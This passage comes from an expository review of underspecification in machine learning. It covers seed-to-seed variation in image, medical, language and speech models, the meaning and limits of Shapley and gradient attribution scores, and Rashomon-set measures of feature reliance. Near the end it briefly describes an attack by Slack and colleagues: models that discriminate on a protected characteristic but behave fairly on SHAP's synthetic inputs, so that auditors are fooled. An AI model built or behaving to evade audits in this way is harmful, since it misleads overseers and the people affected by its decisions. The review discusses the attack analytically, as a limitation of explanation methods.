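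When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to simulated early data, the values they obtained depended on where the fitting algorithm started. A better algorithm would not solve this, since both pairs of values fit the early data. Later data would help, because the two pairs give growth rates of 0.17 and 0.13 by the time a tenth of the population has caught the disease, but hospitals have to plan before then. Doctors could also measure D directly by following individual patients, and then calculate b from the early growth rate.

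Genetic risk scores, which add up contributions from many genetic variants to predict a trait, have a similar ambiguity among their features. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so geneticists group them into clusters and usually include only one from each cluster in the score. Within the population that supplied the data, it makes little difference which one they pick.

D'Amour and colleagues used data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, to build 1,000 scores for eye pressure, each with a different selection of variants from the clusters. The scores performed about equally well on held-out British participants, but their performance varied much more on participants the researchers classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

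This is unusually direct evidence about features, because the researchers chose which variants went into each score. A variant can predict the trait simply because people inherit it along with a neighbouring variant that affects the trait, and how often the two are inherited together differs between populations. Researchers cannot use the held-out British test to distinguish such a variant from the one that affects the trait.

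### Retraining with a new seed

For a neural network, nobody can list the members of F*. D'Amour and colleagues therefore sampled some of them by training the same pipeline several times with different seeds, confirming that the held-out scores were nearly equal, and then giving every model a stress test, an evaluation built to reveal what a model relies on. They made three checks on the results:

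- Size: do the models differ more on the stress test than on the held-out test, and by enough to matter in use?
- Unpredictability: could an engineer have told from the held-out scores which models would do well?
- Systematic difference: do the models behave in consistently different ways, or do they just make scattered errors?

The image experiments used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, and 30 of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. For BiT, the seed varied only in fine-tuning, the last stage of training, which adapts a network to a task. The networks had to name the object in each picture. The stress tests used ObjectNet, a collection of pictures showing everyday objects in unusual positions, and damaged versions of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between models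 in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Some of any such spread is luck, because a test set is finite. To measure how much, Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, changing only the seed. After long training, the best and worst networks differed by 1.4 points on the test set of 10,000 images. But when Jordan split the test set in half, the quarter of the networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan estimated that true accuracy, on unlimited data of the same kind, had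 a standard deviation of only about 0.033 points between seeds.

Jordan also found that whether a network gets one image wrong is nearly independent of whether it gets another wrong. If that holds, chance alone cannot produce a standard deviation in accuracy above √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the average accuracy and n is the number of test images. For ResNet-50 on the 50,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures, this limit is 0.19 points. The observed standard deviation is 0.1, so the fifty networks may be equally accurate on such pictures. On the pixelated versions, the limit is 0.18 points and the observed standard deviation is 2.4, far more than chance could explain. Jordan's independent work also found genuine differences between runs under distribution shift, which supports the argument.

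The results on ObjectNet are weaker. The spread for ResNet-50 is about what chance could produce. Pairs of these networks disagreed on about 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with about 25% of ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. But each network was wrong on about three-quarters of the ObjectNet pictures, and networks that are often wrong can disagree simply because many different wrong answers are possible.

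A larger reservation is that most of the lost accuracy is common to all the models. Pixelation lowered the average accuracy of ResNet-50 by 56 points, while the models typically differed from one another by 2 or 3 points. Underspecification can explain the differences between models, but the shared fall needs another explanation. Fine detail that pixelation destroys may have helped the models fit the training data, or this kind of network may tend to use such detail whether or not it helps.

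### Medical models

D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUC varied more between seeds for this camera than the held-out results suggested it would. A permutation test, which checks how often random groupings of the images would show such a wide spread, gave p = 0.007. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the size of the effect is uncertain with only ten networks.

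The evidence on skin disease is much weaker. The researchers compared ten networks on patients with different skin types, graded from light to dark. Overall accuracy was stable across the networks. Accuracy within some skin types seemed less stable, but small groups can produce wide spreads by chance. In a group of 400 patients, the accuracy of a network that is right 70% of the time could vary by 2.3 points by chance alone. A permutation test gave p = 0.29 for skin type II and p = 0.03 for type IV. Since the researchers tested several types, a single value of 0.03 is not strong evidence.

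D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, add that laypeople trained by dermatologists estimated the skin types from photographs, so some labels may be wrong. They also describe the eye and skin models as research precursors of medical applications. The experiments therefore do not show how much finished products would vary.

A study of health records comes closer to showing which features the models used. The models had to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. Hospital records contain physiological signals, such as blood results, and operational ones, such as the time of day and which tests the doctors ordered. The two kinds are correlated because doctors order more tests for patients who worry them. A model can therefore predict well with different mixtures of the two, but the operational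 signals may change when a hospital changes its routine.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 recurrent networks, which read a record step by step, using five random seeds for each of three designs. They then edited the time of day and the mix of laboratory tests in the records and counted how often each network's prediction changed between "at risk" and "not at risk". Two networks that differed only in their seed had different numbers of changes in each direction, and most of the changes came at different points in the patients' records.

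I think this experiment is stronger evidence about features than the accuracy comparisons are. The researchers changed particular inputs, so they know that those inputs affected the verdicts. A fall in accuracy on a new camera shows only that something about the image matters.

### Gender in language models

For language, D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, a Google language model that developers adapt to particular tasks, from scratch with five seeds. They then adapted each copy to each task with 20 more seeds, which gave 100 predictors per task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are, and another was to work out whom a pronoun refers to.

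The stress test measured how strongly a predictor associated occupations with gender. For sentence similarity, the researchers checked whether a predictor rated a sentence about, say, a nurse as more similar to one about a woman than to one about a man. They correlated this preference with the actual share of women in each occupation. Across the 100 predictors, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In the pronoun task, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

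Accuracy on the ordinary test was only weakly related to these correlations, so a predictor did not need a strong association with gender to do well. This counts against the idea that the data forced the predictors to learn a strong association. But every predictor had a positive correlation, so the data, or some bias that all the training runs shared, seem to have produced some association. The seed affected how much more there was.

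### A repetition on a recent speech model

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found the same pattern in Granite-Speech-2B, a speech recogniser that is newer than BERT and ResNet-50 and built around a language model. They adapted the released model to 460 hours of audiobook recordings, using six seeds. Word error rate, roughly the share of words that a recogniser gets wrong, differed between seeds by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from many speakers. Choosing the model with the lowest error on the audiobooks would have meant choosing the one with the highest error on Common Voice.

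They separated the effects of training from chance in the choice of test recordings more carefully than most of the earlier experiments. Researchers normally report an interval that reflects only which recordings happened to be in the test set. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error in another collection, this interval was 1.76 points wide, while the six models' error rates spanned 4.68 points. The researchers also enlarged a test of accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. The interval for their measure of inequality between accents became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22. If the differences between seeds had come from too small a test set, they should have shrunk as well.

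All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the examples and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. When the researchers retrained with four of the seeds and no dropout, 78% of the spread on the main measure remained. So the order of the examples probably matters most, although the researchers did not control small variations in the hardware's arithmetic.

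Three seeds of a larger version of the model showed a spread of 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 points on Common Voice. Ginjala and colleagues also found that a larger and more varied training set weakened the effect but did not remove it. Their study covers only English and one family of models, and it does not establish which properties of the speech the six models treat differently.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) also reports that the seed had a large effect on a fine-tuned language model. Scores varied between training runs about twice as much as the benchmark's sampling error of 3.4 points would suggest. This is evidence that training is variable, but underspecification requires models that perform equally well on held-out data and differ elsewhere.

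The effects of seeds are harder to study in the first stage of training, which is the most expensive. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new training runs of small language models in *PolyPythias*, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes. The largest model has 410 million parameters, so these runs are a limited guide to how a new seed would change a leading model.

### Making models differ on purpose

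Retraining with a new seed produces only those members of F* that ordinary training tends to reach. D'Amour and colleagues therefore call variation between seeds a conservative indicator of underspecification. Disagreement between the models shows that the choice was open, but it may have been open even when they agree.

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained models on collages of four tiles, which show a handwritten digit, a digit from a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four tiles always matched the label, so a model could use any of them to predict it. In each of four tests, only one tile still matched and the others were random. Models trained in the ordinary way scored about 99% when the handwritten digit was the matching tile and about 50%, no better than guessing, in the other tests. They had learned to use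 a few pixels of the handwritten digit.

The data favoured no tile. Ordinary training runs produce models that rely on the digit because handwritten zeros and ones are easier to tell apart than coats and pullovers, so someone who compared only those runs might wrongly conclude that the data favoured the digit. A fault that all the models share can therefore come from a preference built into the training procedure, and does not prove that the data favoured it.

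Teney and colleagues therefore train several models together and penalise them for depending on the same features. The penalty uses each model's input gradient, which lists how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. For every pair of models and every training example, the penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the lesion example, the gradient is (w, 1 − w). The penalty is 1 for two models with the same w, and 0.5 for a model with w = 1 and one with w = 0.5. It is 0 only when one model uses just the lesion and the other just the marker.

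This requirement is too easy to satisfy with images, because each model can depend on a different small set of pixels and still behave like the others on real pictures. A second penalty therefore keeps each gradient close to the directions in which natural images vary. The method learns these directions from unlabeled images.

The best model for each test, out of eight trained this way with some further refinement, averaged 85.4% across the four tests. Ordinary training averaged 62.5%, and training directly on data like the test data gave 85.5%. Eight models trained with only the first penalty reached 63.0%.

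The unlabelled images came from both the training and test sets, so they included combinations of tiles missing from training. If the lesion and marker always appeared together in the unlabelled scans, the only natural variation would be a change in both at once, and the second penalty would pull every model towards w = 0.5. The method therefore needs unlabelled examples of the missing combinations, though it doesn't need labels for them.

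Teney and colleagues also tried the method on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. Ten networks that other researchers had trained on it, differing only in their seeds, varied widely in accuracy at new hospitals. Teney and colleagues kept one network's internal features fixed and retrained only the classifier that turns them into a diagnosis. With ordinary training, accuracy at the test hospitals was 68.4% and hardly depended on the seed. The best classifiers trained with both penalties reached 81.6%, or 82.5% after refinement. The network had therefore already learned features that work at the new hospitals, but ordinary training of the classifier made poor use of them.

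The gains were smaller on questions about photographs. The best accuracy on questions with rare answers rose from 66.5% to 72.5% with three models, and maps of the image regions the models relied on became somewhat less similar.

They propose measuring the degree of underspecification by the largest group of models that all have low training and validation error but disagree with one another on almost every case from outside the training distribution. The measure is the group's volume as a share of the volume of all the models considered. This definition is too strict for yes-or-no predictions. If model A disagrees with both B and C on almost every case, B and C must agree on almost every case, so the group can contain only two models. The method needs only models that depend on different features, and there can be as many of those as there are ways in which the inputs vary. The method is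 more useful for showing that the data leave the choice of features open than for measuring how open it is.

The reported accuracies can be achieved only if someone can pick the best model. In the tissue experiment, the model that did best at one set of new hospitals was usually not the best at another, and accuracy at the original hospitals did not show which model would do best at either. Teney and colleagues found that fewer than 1,000 labelled images from the test hospitals were enough to rank the models almost perfectly. They suggest that if such images are unavailable, an expert could inspect the features each model relies on, but this requires a trustworthy way to show those features.

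## The view that attribution scores show what a model relies on

Even when the data don't determine which features a model uses, each training run produces one model. In the lesion example, that model has a single value of the weight w. Supporters of feature attribution therefore treat reliance as a property of a fixed function, and they can compute each feature's score for a particular case regardless of how the pipeline produced the model.

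The argument is strongest when the features are the numbers that enter the program. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* points out that with high-level features, such as a lesion in an image, something unmeasured may affect both the feature and the prediction. For example, scans with lesions may also be grainy, and the output may depend on the graininess instead.

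### How the scores work

Many attribution methods use the Shapley value, which game theorists developed to divide a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the payoff that a group of players S can earn without the others. When player i joins the group, the payoff changes by

v(S with i) − v(S).

The Shapley value of i is the average of this change over every order in which the players could join. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, explain that it is the only way of dividing the whole payoff that satisfies three axioms:

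- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of its shares in each.

To apply this to a model, researchers treat the features as players. They define v(S) as the expected output when the features in S keep their values from the case in question and other values replace those of the remaining features. The scores then add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output, a property called completeness.

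An image has too many subsets of pixels for an exact calculation, so gradient methods are common there. The simplest displays the input gradient as a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. Integrated Gradients compares the case x with a baseline x′, such as a black image. It follows a straight line from x′ to x and adds up the gradient on the way:

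score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + a(x − x′)) da.

These scores also satisfy completeness, with the baseline output in place of the average output. If the model is wL + (1 − w)M, the scan has both features and the baseline has neither, the scores are correctly w for the lesion and 1 − w for the marker.

### What stands in for a missing feature

A program that takes a lesion and a marker as inputs cannot run on the lesion alone, so the Shapley calculation needs a substitute value for the marker. The two main ways to choose one are called interventional and observational. The interventional version draws values for the missing features from the data, regardless of the features that are present. The observational version draws them only from cases that match the current case on the features that are present.

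One example is the model f = L, which uses only the lesion, applied to a scan with L = M = 1. Both features are 1 in half of the training scans and 0 in the other half.

| Features that keep their values | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, observational |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lesion only | 1 | 1 |
| Marker only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the third row. A marker in the training data always comes with a lesion, so the observational version fills in a lesion whenever the marker is present. In the interventional version, the lesion adds 0.5 whether it is added first or second, and the marker adds nothing, so the lesion scores 0.5 and the marker scores 0. In the observational version, whichever feature is added first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so both score 0.25, although the model never uses the marker.

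Janzing and colleagues use an equivalent example to argue for the interventional version. They reason that when an investigator sets some of a program's inputs by hand, the other inputs keep their usual distribution, so the draws should come from that distribution. Lundberg and Lee, who created the popular software package SHAP, defined its scores in the observational way, but the software approximated them with independent draws, which are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation correct and the definition wrong, and they warn against trying to improve the software by bringing it closer to its definition.

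The choice between interventional and observational scores matters a great deal for underspecified models. For the general model wL + (1 − w)M, the interventional scores are w/2 and (1 − w)/2, which determine w. The observational scores are both 0.25 for every w, so they are the same for a model that uses only the lesion and one that uses only the marker.

The main objection to the interventional version is that it runs the model on inputs that never occur. To fill in the third row of the table, it needs scans with a marker and no lesion. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. Drawing the third feature independently of the others almost always breaks that rule, and the model's output then depends on how it happens to extrapolate. They argue that such outputs may be irrelevant to explaining a real case.

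This objection is persuasive if the strange inputs will not occur in use either. But the models in the lesion example differ only on scans that never occur in training, so a method that avoids such scans cannot tell the models apart. A hospital with both scanners would produce those scans. The objection is more serious for photographs and X-rays, where swapping pixels at random can produce images that no hospital would produce.

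However, Kumar and colleagues do not favour the observational version. It requires estimating how every subset of features varies with the others, and its scores depend on which redundant features an analyst includes. If someone adds the scanner's serial number to the lesion data as a third feature that always agrees with the other two, the lesion's observational score falls from 0.25 to about 0.17, even though the model hasn't changed. The lesion's interventional score stays at 0.5.

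Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, defend both versions and argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They recommend interventional scores, which are "true to the model", for learning about a particular model. Observational scores are "true to the data" because they respect its correlations, so they may be preferable when the model is used to learn about the world.

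Their first test concerned loans. They trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers would default, ranked each applicant's features by score, and set up to ten of them to their average values, starting with the highest. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This is close to a mathematical certainty. In a linear model, the interventional score of a feature is

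weight × (value − average value),

which is exactly how much the output changes when the feature moves to its average. The test confirms that the scores answer this question, but a linear model is the easiest case.

The second test used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response from 40 of the genes and fitted a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the others. More of the 40 genes ranked near the top by observational scores than by interventional scores, because a gene that the lasso dropped can still have a high observational score. But interventional scores also did better when the researchers replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features, so the benefit does not require observational scores. A high observational score is only a reason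 to test a gene in the laboratory, since the gene may just be correlated with one that matters.

Chen and colleagues also suggest using observational scores to detect bias. They fitted a model of five-year mortality to data on 25,535 people and left out body mass index. The observational method still gave body mass index a score, because the index is correlated with features in the model. An auditor could score a protected characteristic in the same way. A high score would show that the output is associated with that characteristic, but not which inputs are responsible. The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis could also find proxies for a protected characteristic.

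A third version requires the investigator to already know the causal relationships among the real features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) considers what would happen if the present features were set by intervening in the world, rather than merely observed. The resulting scores equal the interventional ones if two features are correlated only through a common cause, but differ if one feature causes the other.

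Researchers have not settled on one version. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes both as useful, the interventional version for models that use few features and the observational version for highly correlated inputs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial. Its lists of who supports each version are also the reverse of those given by Chen and colleagues, so anyone reading a published score should check how the software computed it.

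### When a score is an effect in the world

Interventional scores concern the program, but under some conditions they also estimate a real effect. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, examined the partial dependence plot, a common way to display one feature's influence. To draw it, an analyst sets the feature to a value x in every case, leaves the other features C as recorded, and averages the model's outputs:

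PD(x) = average over C of f(x, C).

Pearl's back-door adjustment, a formula for estimating the effect of an intervention from observed data, has the same form:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = average over C of E[Y | X = x, C].

The plot therefore estimates the real effect of X if f is a good estimate of the expected outcome and C meets two conditions. No feature in C can be an effect of X, and the features in C must together block every back-door path, which roughly means accounting for every common cause of X and Y. For a model that adds up a contribution from each feature, the interventional Shapley score for X is the plot's height at the case's value of X, minus the model's average output, so the same conditions apply to the score.

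An unrecorded common cause violates the second condition. In the earlier example of omitted-variable bias, the partial dependence plot of the regression is a line with a slope of 1. This correctly describes how the model's predictions change with X, but changing X did nothing to Y.

Even when every common cause is recorded, the formula requires data on all the relevant combinations of features. In the lesion example, the partial dependence plot for the lesion rises by w as L goes from 0 to 1. Two analysts with the same data and causal assumptions could therefore report any two effects between 0 and 1, depending on which model their training produced.

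Zhao and Hastie applied the method to house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assumed that air pollution does not affect the other recorded features, such as crime and distance to the city centre, and that these features block every back-door path. In plots from three kinds of model, pollution seemed to make little difference to prices until nitrogen oxides reached about 0.67 parts per ten million, when prices dropped. They left open whether the drop was causal or came from remaining confounding.

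### Features that help without being related to the outcome

A feature can also earn a high score without any statistical relation to the outcome. Haufe and colleagues drew attention to such features, known as suppressor variables, in 2014. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe their example, which works as follows. Let D be 1 for an ill patient and −1 for a healthy one. A machine's first reading is A = D + N, where N is random interference, and its second reading, B, is N alone. The model

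f = A − B

equals D every time. B is unrelated to the disease, so a doctor who saw only B could do no better than guess. If N follows a standard normal distribution, the sign of A alone gives the right diagnosis in about 84% of cases, and subtracting B raises this to 100%.

Suppose N is −1 for an ill patient, so that A is 0 and B is −1. Both readings average 0, so by the formula for linear models the interventional score of A is 1 × 0 = 0 and that of B is −1 × −1 = 1. B gets all the credit, although it is unrelated to the disease. Other methods also credit B. One is permutation importance, which measures how much the error rises when an investigator shuffles a feature's values among the cases. Shuffling B raises the average squared error from 0 to 2, while shuffling A raises it to 4.

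Wilming and colleagues derive similar results for gradients and partial dependence plots when the noise in two features is correlated. They consider the scores misleading because they define a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), applied the same standard and found that many popular methods performed poorly.

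The scores are right by the definition of reliance used here. Editing B changes the model's output, and the model would fail at a hospital where B no longer recorded the interference. Haufe and colleagues proposed instead using each feature's covariance with the output, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. This removes the suppressor from the explanation but also hides the model's dependence on it.

A confounded feature, such as a hospital's label, can also get a high score, so B's high score does not show that B is a sign of disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that methods that assign importance to suppressors cannot answer causal questions, including questions about confounding. *cc-Shapley* (2026) likewise argues that measuring the importance of several features together requires causal context.

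### Why very different models can have the same scores

The problems so far concern what a score means outside the program. There is also a problem with what it shows about the program itself. Here are three models that all fit the lesion data perfectly, with interventional Shapley scores for a scan that has both features:

| Model's output | Score of lesion | Score of marker | Output if someone removes the marker |
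|---|---|---|---|
| Average of L and M | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 if at least one is present | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 only if both are present | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The earlier test of removing one feature at a time failed on the second model. Shapley scores do better there because they average over the orders in which features are added, so both features get credit. But all three models get the same scores, so nobody could use them to predict the effect of removing the marker.

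The sign of a score can also mislead. Kumar and colleagues consider the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0, so a person with x = 1 gets an output of 2 and a score of 2. Raising x would lower this person's output, which is already at its maximum, even though the score is positive. Rankings can fail too. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for some yes-or-no functions, a feature that appears in no irreducible rule explaining the output scores higher than one that does.

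*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result that applies to every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including interventional SHAP and, under mild conditions, Integrated Gradients. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, it gives each feature the score that feature would get if its function were the whole model.

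Suppose an investigator wants to know how a model's output depends on one feature near its current value, for instance whether the output is flat or rising there. The theorem assumes that the feature can also take values outside this neighbourhood, and that some of those values occur in the baseline data. It also assumes that the class of models includes some that behave in each of these ways inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this second assumption.

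Now consider any rule that uses only the scores to decide between the two behaviours. Its sensitivity is the lowest chance, over all models with the second behaviour, that it detects that behaviour. Its specificity is the lowest chance, over all models with the first, that it correctly reports the first. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves equality, so no such rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

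A model with one feature shows why. Let the feature's value be 0 for the present case, and let the baseline contain 0 and 1 equally often. By completeness, the score must be the output at 0 minus the average output:

f(0) − [f(0) + f(1)]/2 = [f(0) − f(1)]/2.

This formula does not include the slope near 0, so a model that is flat there and one that rises steeply get the same score if their outputs at 0 and 1 match. An adversary can also produce any score by changing f(1) while keeping the model's behaviour near 0 the same. The general proof does this with a wider baseline, adjusting the outputs far from the case until the average gives the desired score. Linearity then extends the argument to models with many features, because each feature's function can be adjusted separately.

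This is a worst-case result. It does not apply when the models are known to be linear, and it does not show that ordinary training produces models like those used in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, with ten seeds for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to measure how the output changed. They then checked if the scores could predict whether raising the feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it.

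SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Three simpler methods sometimes did much better on tabular data: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a small linear model near the input). On images, every method performed about as well as guessing.

A defender can reply that these tests measure the effects of small changes, whereas SHAP compares a case with the whole baseline. The image tests also treated each pixel as a feature, and few people care about a single pixel. For both reasons, the experiments show less about the effect of removing a whole lesion or marker. But the three models in the table above respond differently to such a removal and still have identical scores, so the problem also arises with larger edits.

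*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of features instead. It proves that scores for individual features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that group scores can succeed in such cases. A single score for the lesion and marker together would be accurate, but it would not show how much the model relies on each, which a hospital needs to know.

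Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to ask and then running the model on many edited inputs. If there is a limit on how steeply the output can change, enough random edits will find a dependence with any desired probability. In their example, about 20,000 runs detect whether ten watermark pixels affect the output, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the investigator needs to know which features to suspect.

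### Random weights and manipulated explanations

Other evidence concerns whether attributions reflect the model at all. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish. The paper cites a 2018 study in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' trained weights with random numbers and found that saliency maps could still look plausible. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method that produces equally convincing maps for it provides poor evidence of what the trained network learned.

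The test counts against some methods more than others. A random network is still a function of its pixels, and an accurate map of it may look sensible by chance. A method fails only if its scores barely change when the weights do. In the lesion example, replacing w with a random number between 0 and 1 would change the gradient and the interventional Shapley scores, but the observational scores would stay at 0.25 each. The impossibility theorem shows that passing the test is not enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends routine comparison with randomised networks but calls it a low bar.

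The same paper cites a 2019 finding by Dombrowski and colleagues, who constructed inputs on which a network's output stayed the same while its attribution map changed arbitrarily. It interprets this as underspecification in the explanations themselves, since two very different maps fit the same output equally well. A defender of gradients could answer that a model can depend on its input in different ways at two points where its output is the same. The function x² equals 1 at both x = 1 and x = −1, but it is rising at the first and falling at the second, so the gradients differ and both are correct.

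That answer is a better defense of the mathematics than of how people use the maps. The paper also cites Ghorbani and colleagues, who found that minor changes to the input can substantially change the map. If two scans that look alike to a radiologist have very different maps, neither map is a reliable summary of what the model uses on scans of that kind.

Someone can also manipulate the model instead of the input. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on a protected characteristic in realistic cases but behave differently on the artificial cases that the interventional version of SHAP generates. The resulting explanations make the models look fair. This attack matters most when the company that built the model has a reason to mislead the auditor.

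Attribution scores can mislead users even without an attack. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP scores represent but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should treat explanations as statistical estimates, which means stating their assumptions, measuring uncertainty and checking whether the evidence allows only one answer.

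Even a perfect attribution method would describe only the trained model it was applied to. Retraining with a new seed could produce a second model with the same held-out score but quite different attributions, and each set of attributions would be correct for its own model.

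## The view that the whole set of good models should be reported

If many models predict equally well, chance partly determines which one an analyst trains, and therefore which features that model uses. Some statisticians therefore want analysts to report how much a feature matters across all the good models.

The argument goes back to Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*. He considers an analyst who has 30 variables and wants the best linear regression that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five, and usually many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman gives three equations as an illustration. The first two share no variables, and the first and third share only one, whose coefficient is −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other. He calls the existence of many different models with about the same error the Rashomon effect, after a film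 in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same crime.

Breiman illustrated the effect with those equations, and he also saw it in experiments. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree (a model that sorts cases by a series of questions) with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights, he found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes that people who fit models to learn how their data arose cannot tell which model generated the data.

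One remedy Breiman suggests is to combine the competing models, which can make predictions more accurate and more stable but does not identify the right feature. In the lesion example, averaging models with w spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives a model with w = 0.5, which depends equally on the marker and the lesion.

### Model class reliance

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned Breiman's observation into a measure. They use a form of permutation importance, defining a single model's reliance on a feature as the ratio of the model's error after shuffling that feature to its error before, but say that the difference would also work. The lesion example requires the difference, because every model there has zero error before shuffling, which makes the ratio undefined.

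Suppose that half of the scans have both features and half have neither. Shuffling gives each scan a random lesion value L′, so the output changes from D to wL′ + (1 − w)D and misses the diagnosis by w(L′ − D). L′ differs from D half the time, and the squared miss is then w². The average squared error therefore rises from 0 to

w²/2.

By the same reasoning, shuffling the marker raises it to (1 − w)²/2.

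Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance of any model in the Rashomon set. Fisher and colleagues measure the allowed margin from the error of a reference model, fixed in advance, rather than from the lowest possible error. In the lesion example, all the models have equal error, so reliance on the lesion and reliance on the marker each range from 0 to 0.5.

No good model can ignore both features, because a good model that doesn't rely on the lesion has a reliance of 0.5 on the marker. Those two ranges alone don't show this. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method by Dong and Rudin that keeps this information by plotting each good model as a point whose coordinates are the importance of each feature to that model.

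### What a range shows

If the top of the range is low, no good model relies much on the feature, and Fisher and colleagues conclude that analysts can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the bottom of the range is high, every good model relies on the feature substantially. Both conclusions hold whatever algorithm produced the model, as long as the model belongs to the class and is accurate enough.

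A wide range, such as 0 to 0.5, shows that some good models use the feature heavily and others hardly at all, but not which kind a hospital has bought. The supporters of attribution are right that the hospital has to test its own model to find out.

A narrow range is more informative about the data, but it does not show that a feature is safe to use. If traces of the hospital improve the held-out score by more than the margin, as they could in the X-ray study, the range for this spurious feature will lie entirely above zero.

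Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a commercial program that scores American defendants for their risk of reoffending. They could not inspect the program, so they studied models that predict its scores for violent reoffending, using records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They counted a model as good if its error was at most about 10% higher than the reference model's.

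| Variables shuffled | Range of reliance (ratio of errors) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences and whether the charge is a felony | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

They conclude that race and sex play at most a modest part in the score. This assumes that at least one good model relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unrecorded proxies for them. They also warn that prior convictions can act as a proxy for race, because arrest rates differ between groups. A low figure in the first row therefore does not show that the score is independent of race.

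Like interventional scores, shuffling can create cases that never occur, so Fisher and colleagues offer a conditional version. In the lesion example, it exchanges lesion values only between scans with the same marker value. Those scans also have the same lesion value, so the exchange changes nothing and the reliance is 0 for every w. This correctly shows that neither feature adds information to the other. But nearly all the good models still depend on the lesion, and the range of 0 to 0 does not rule out that dependence.

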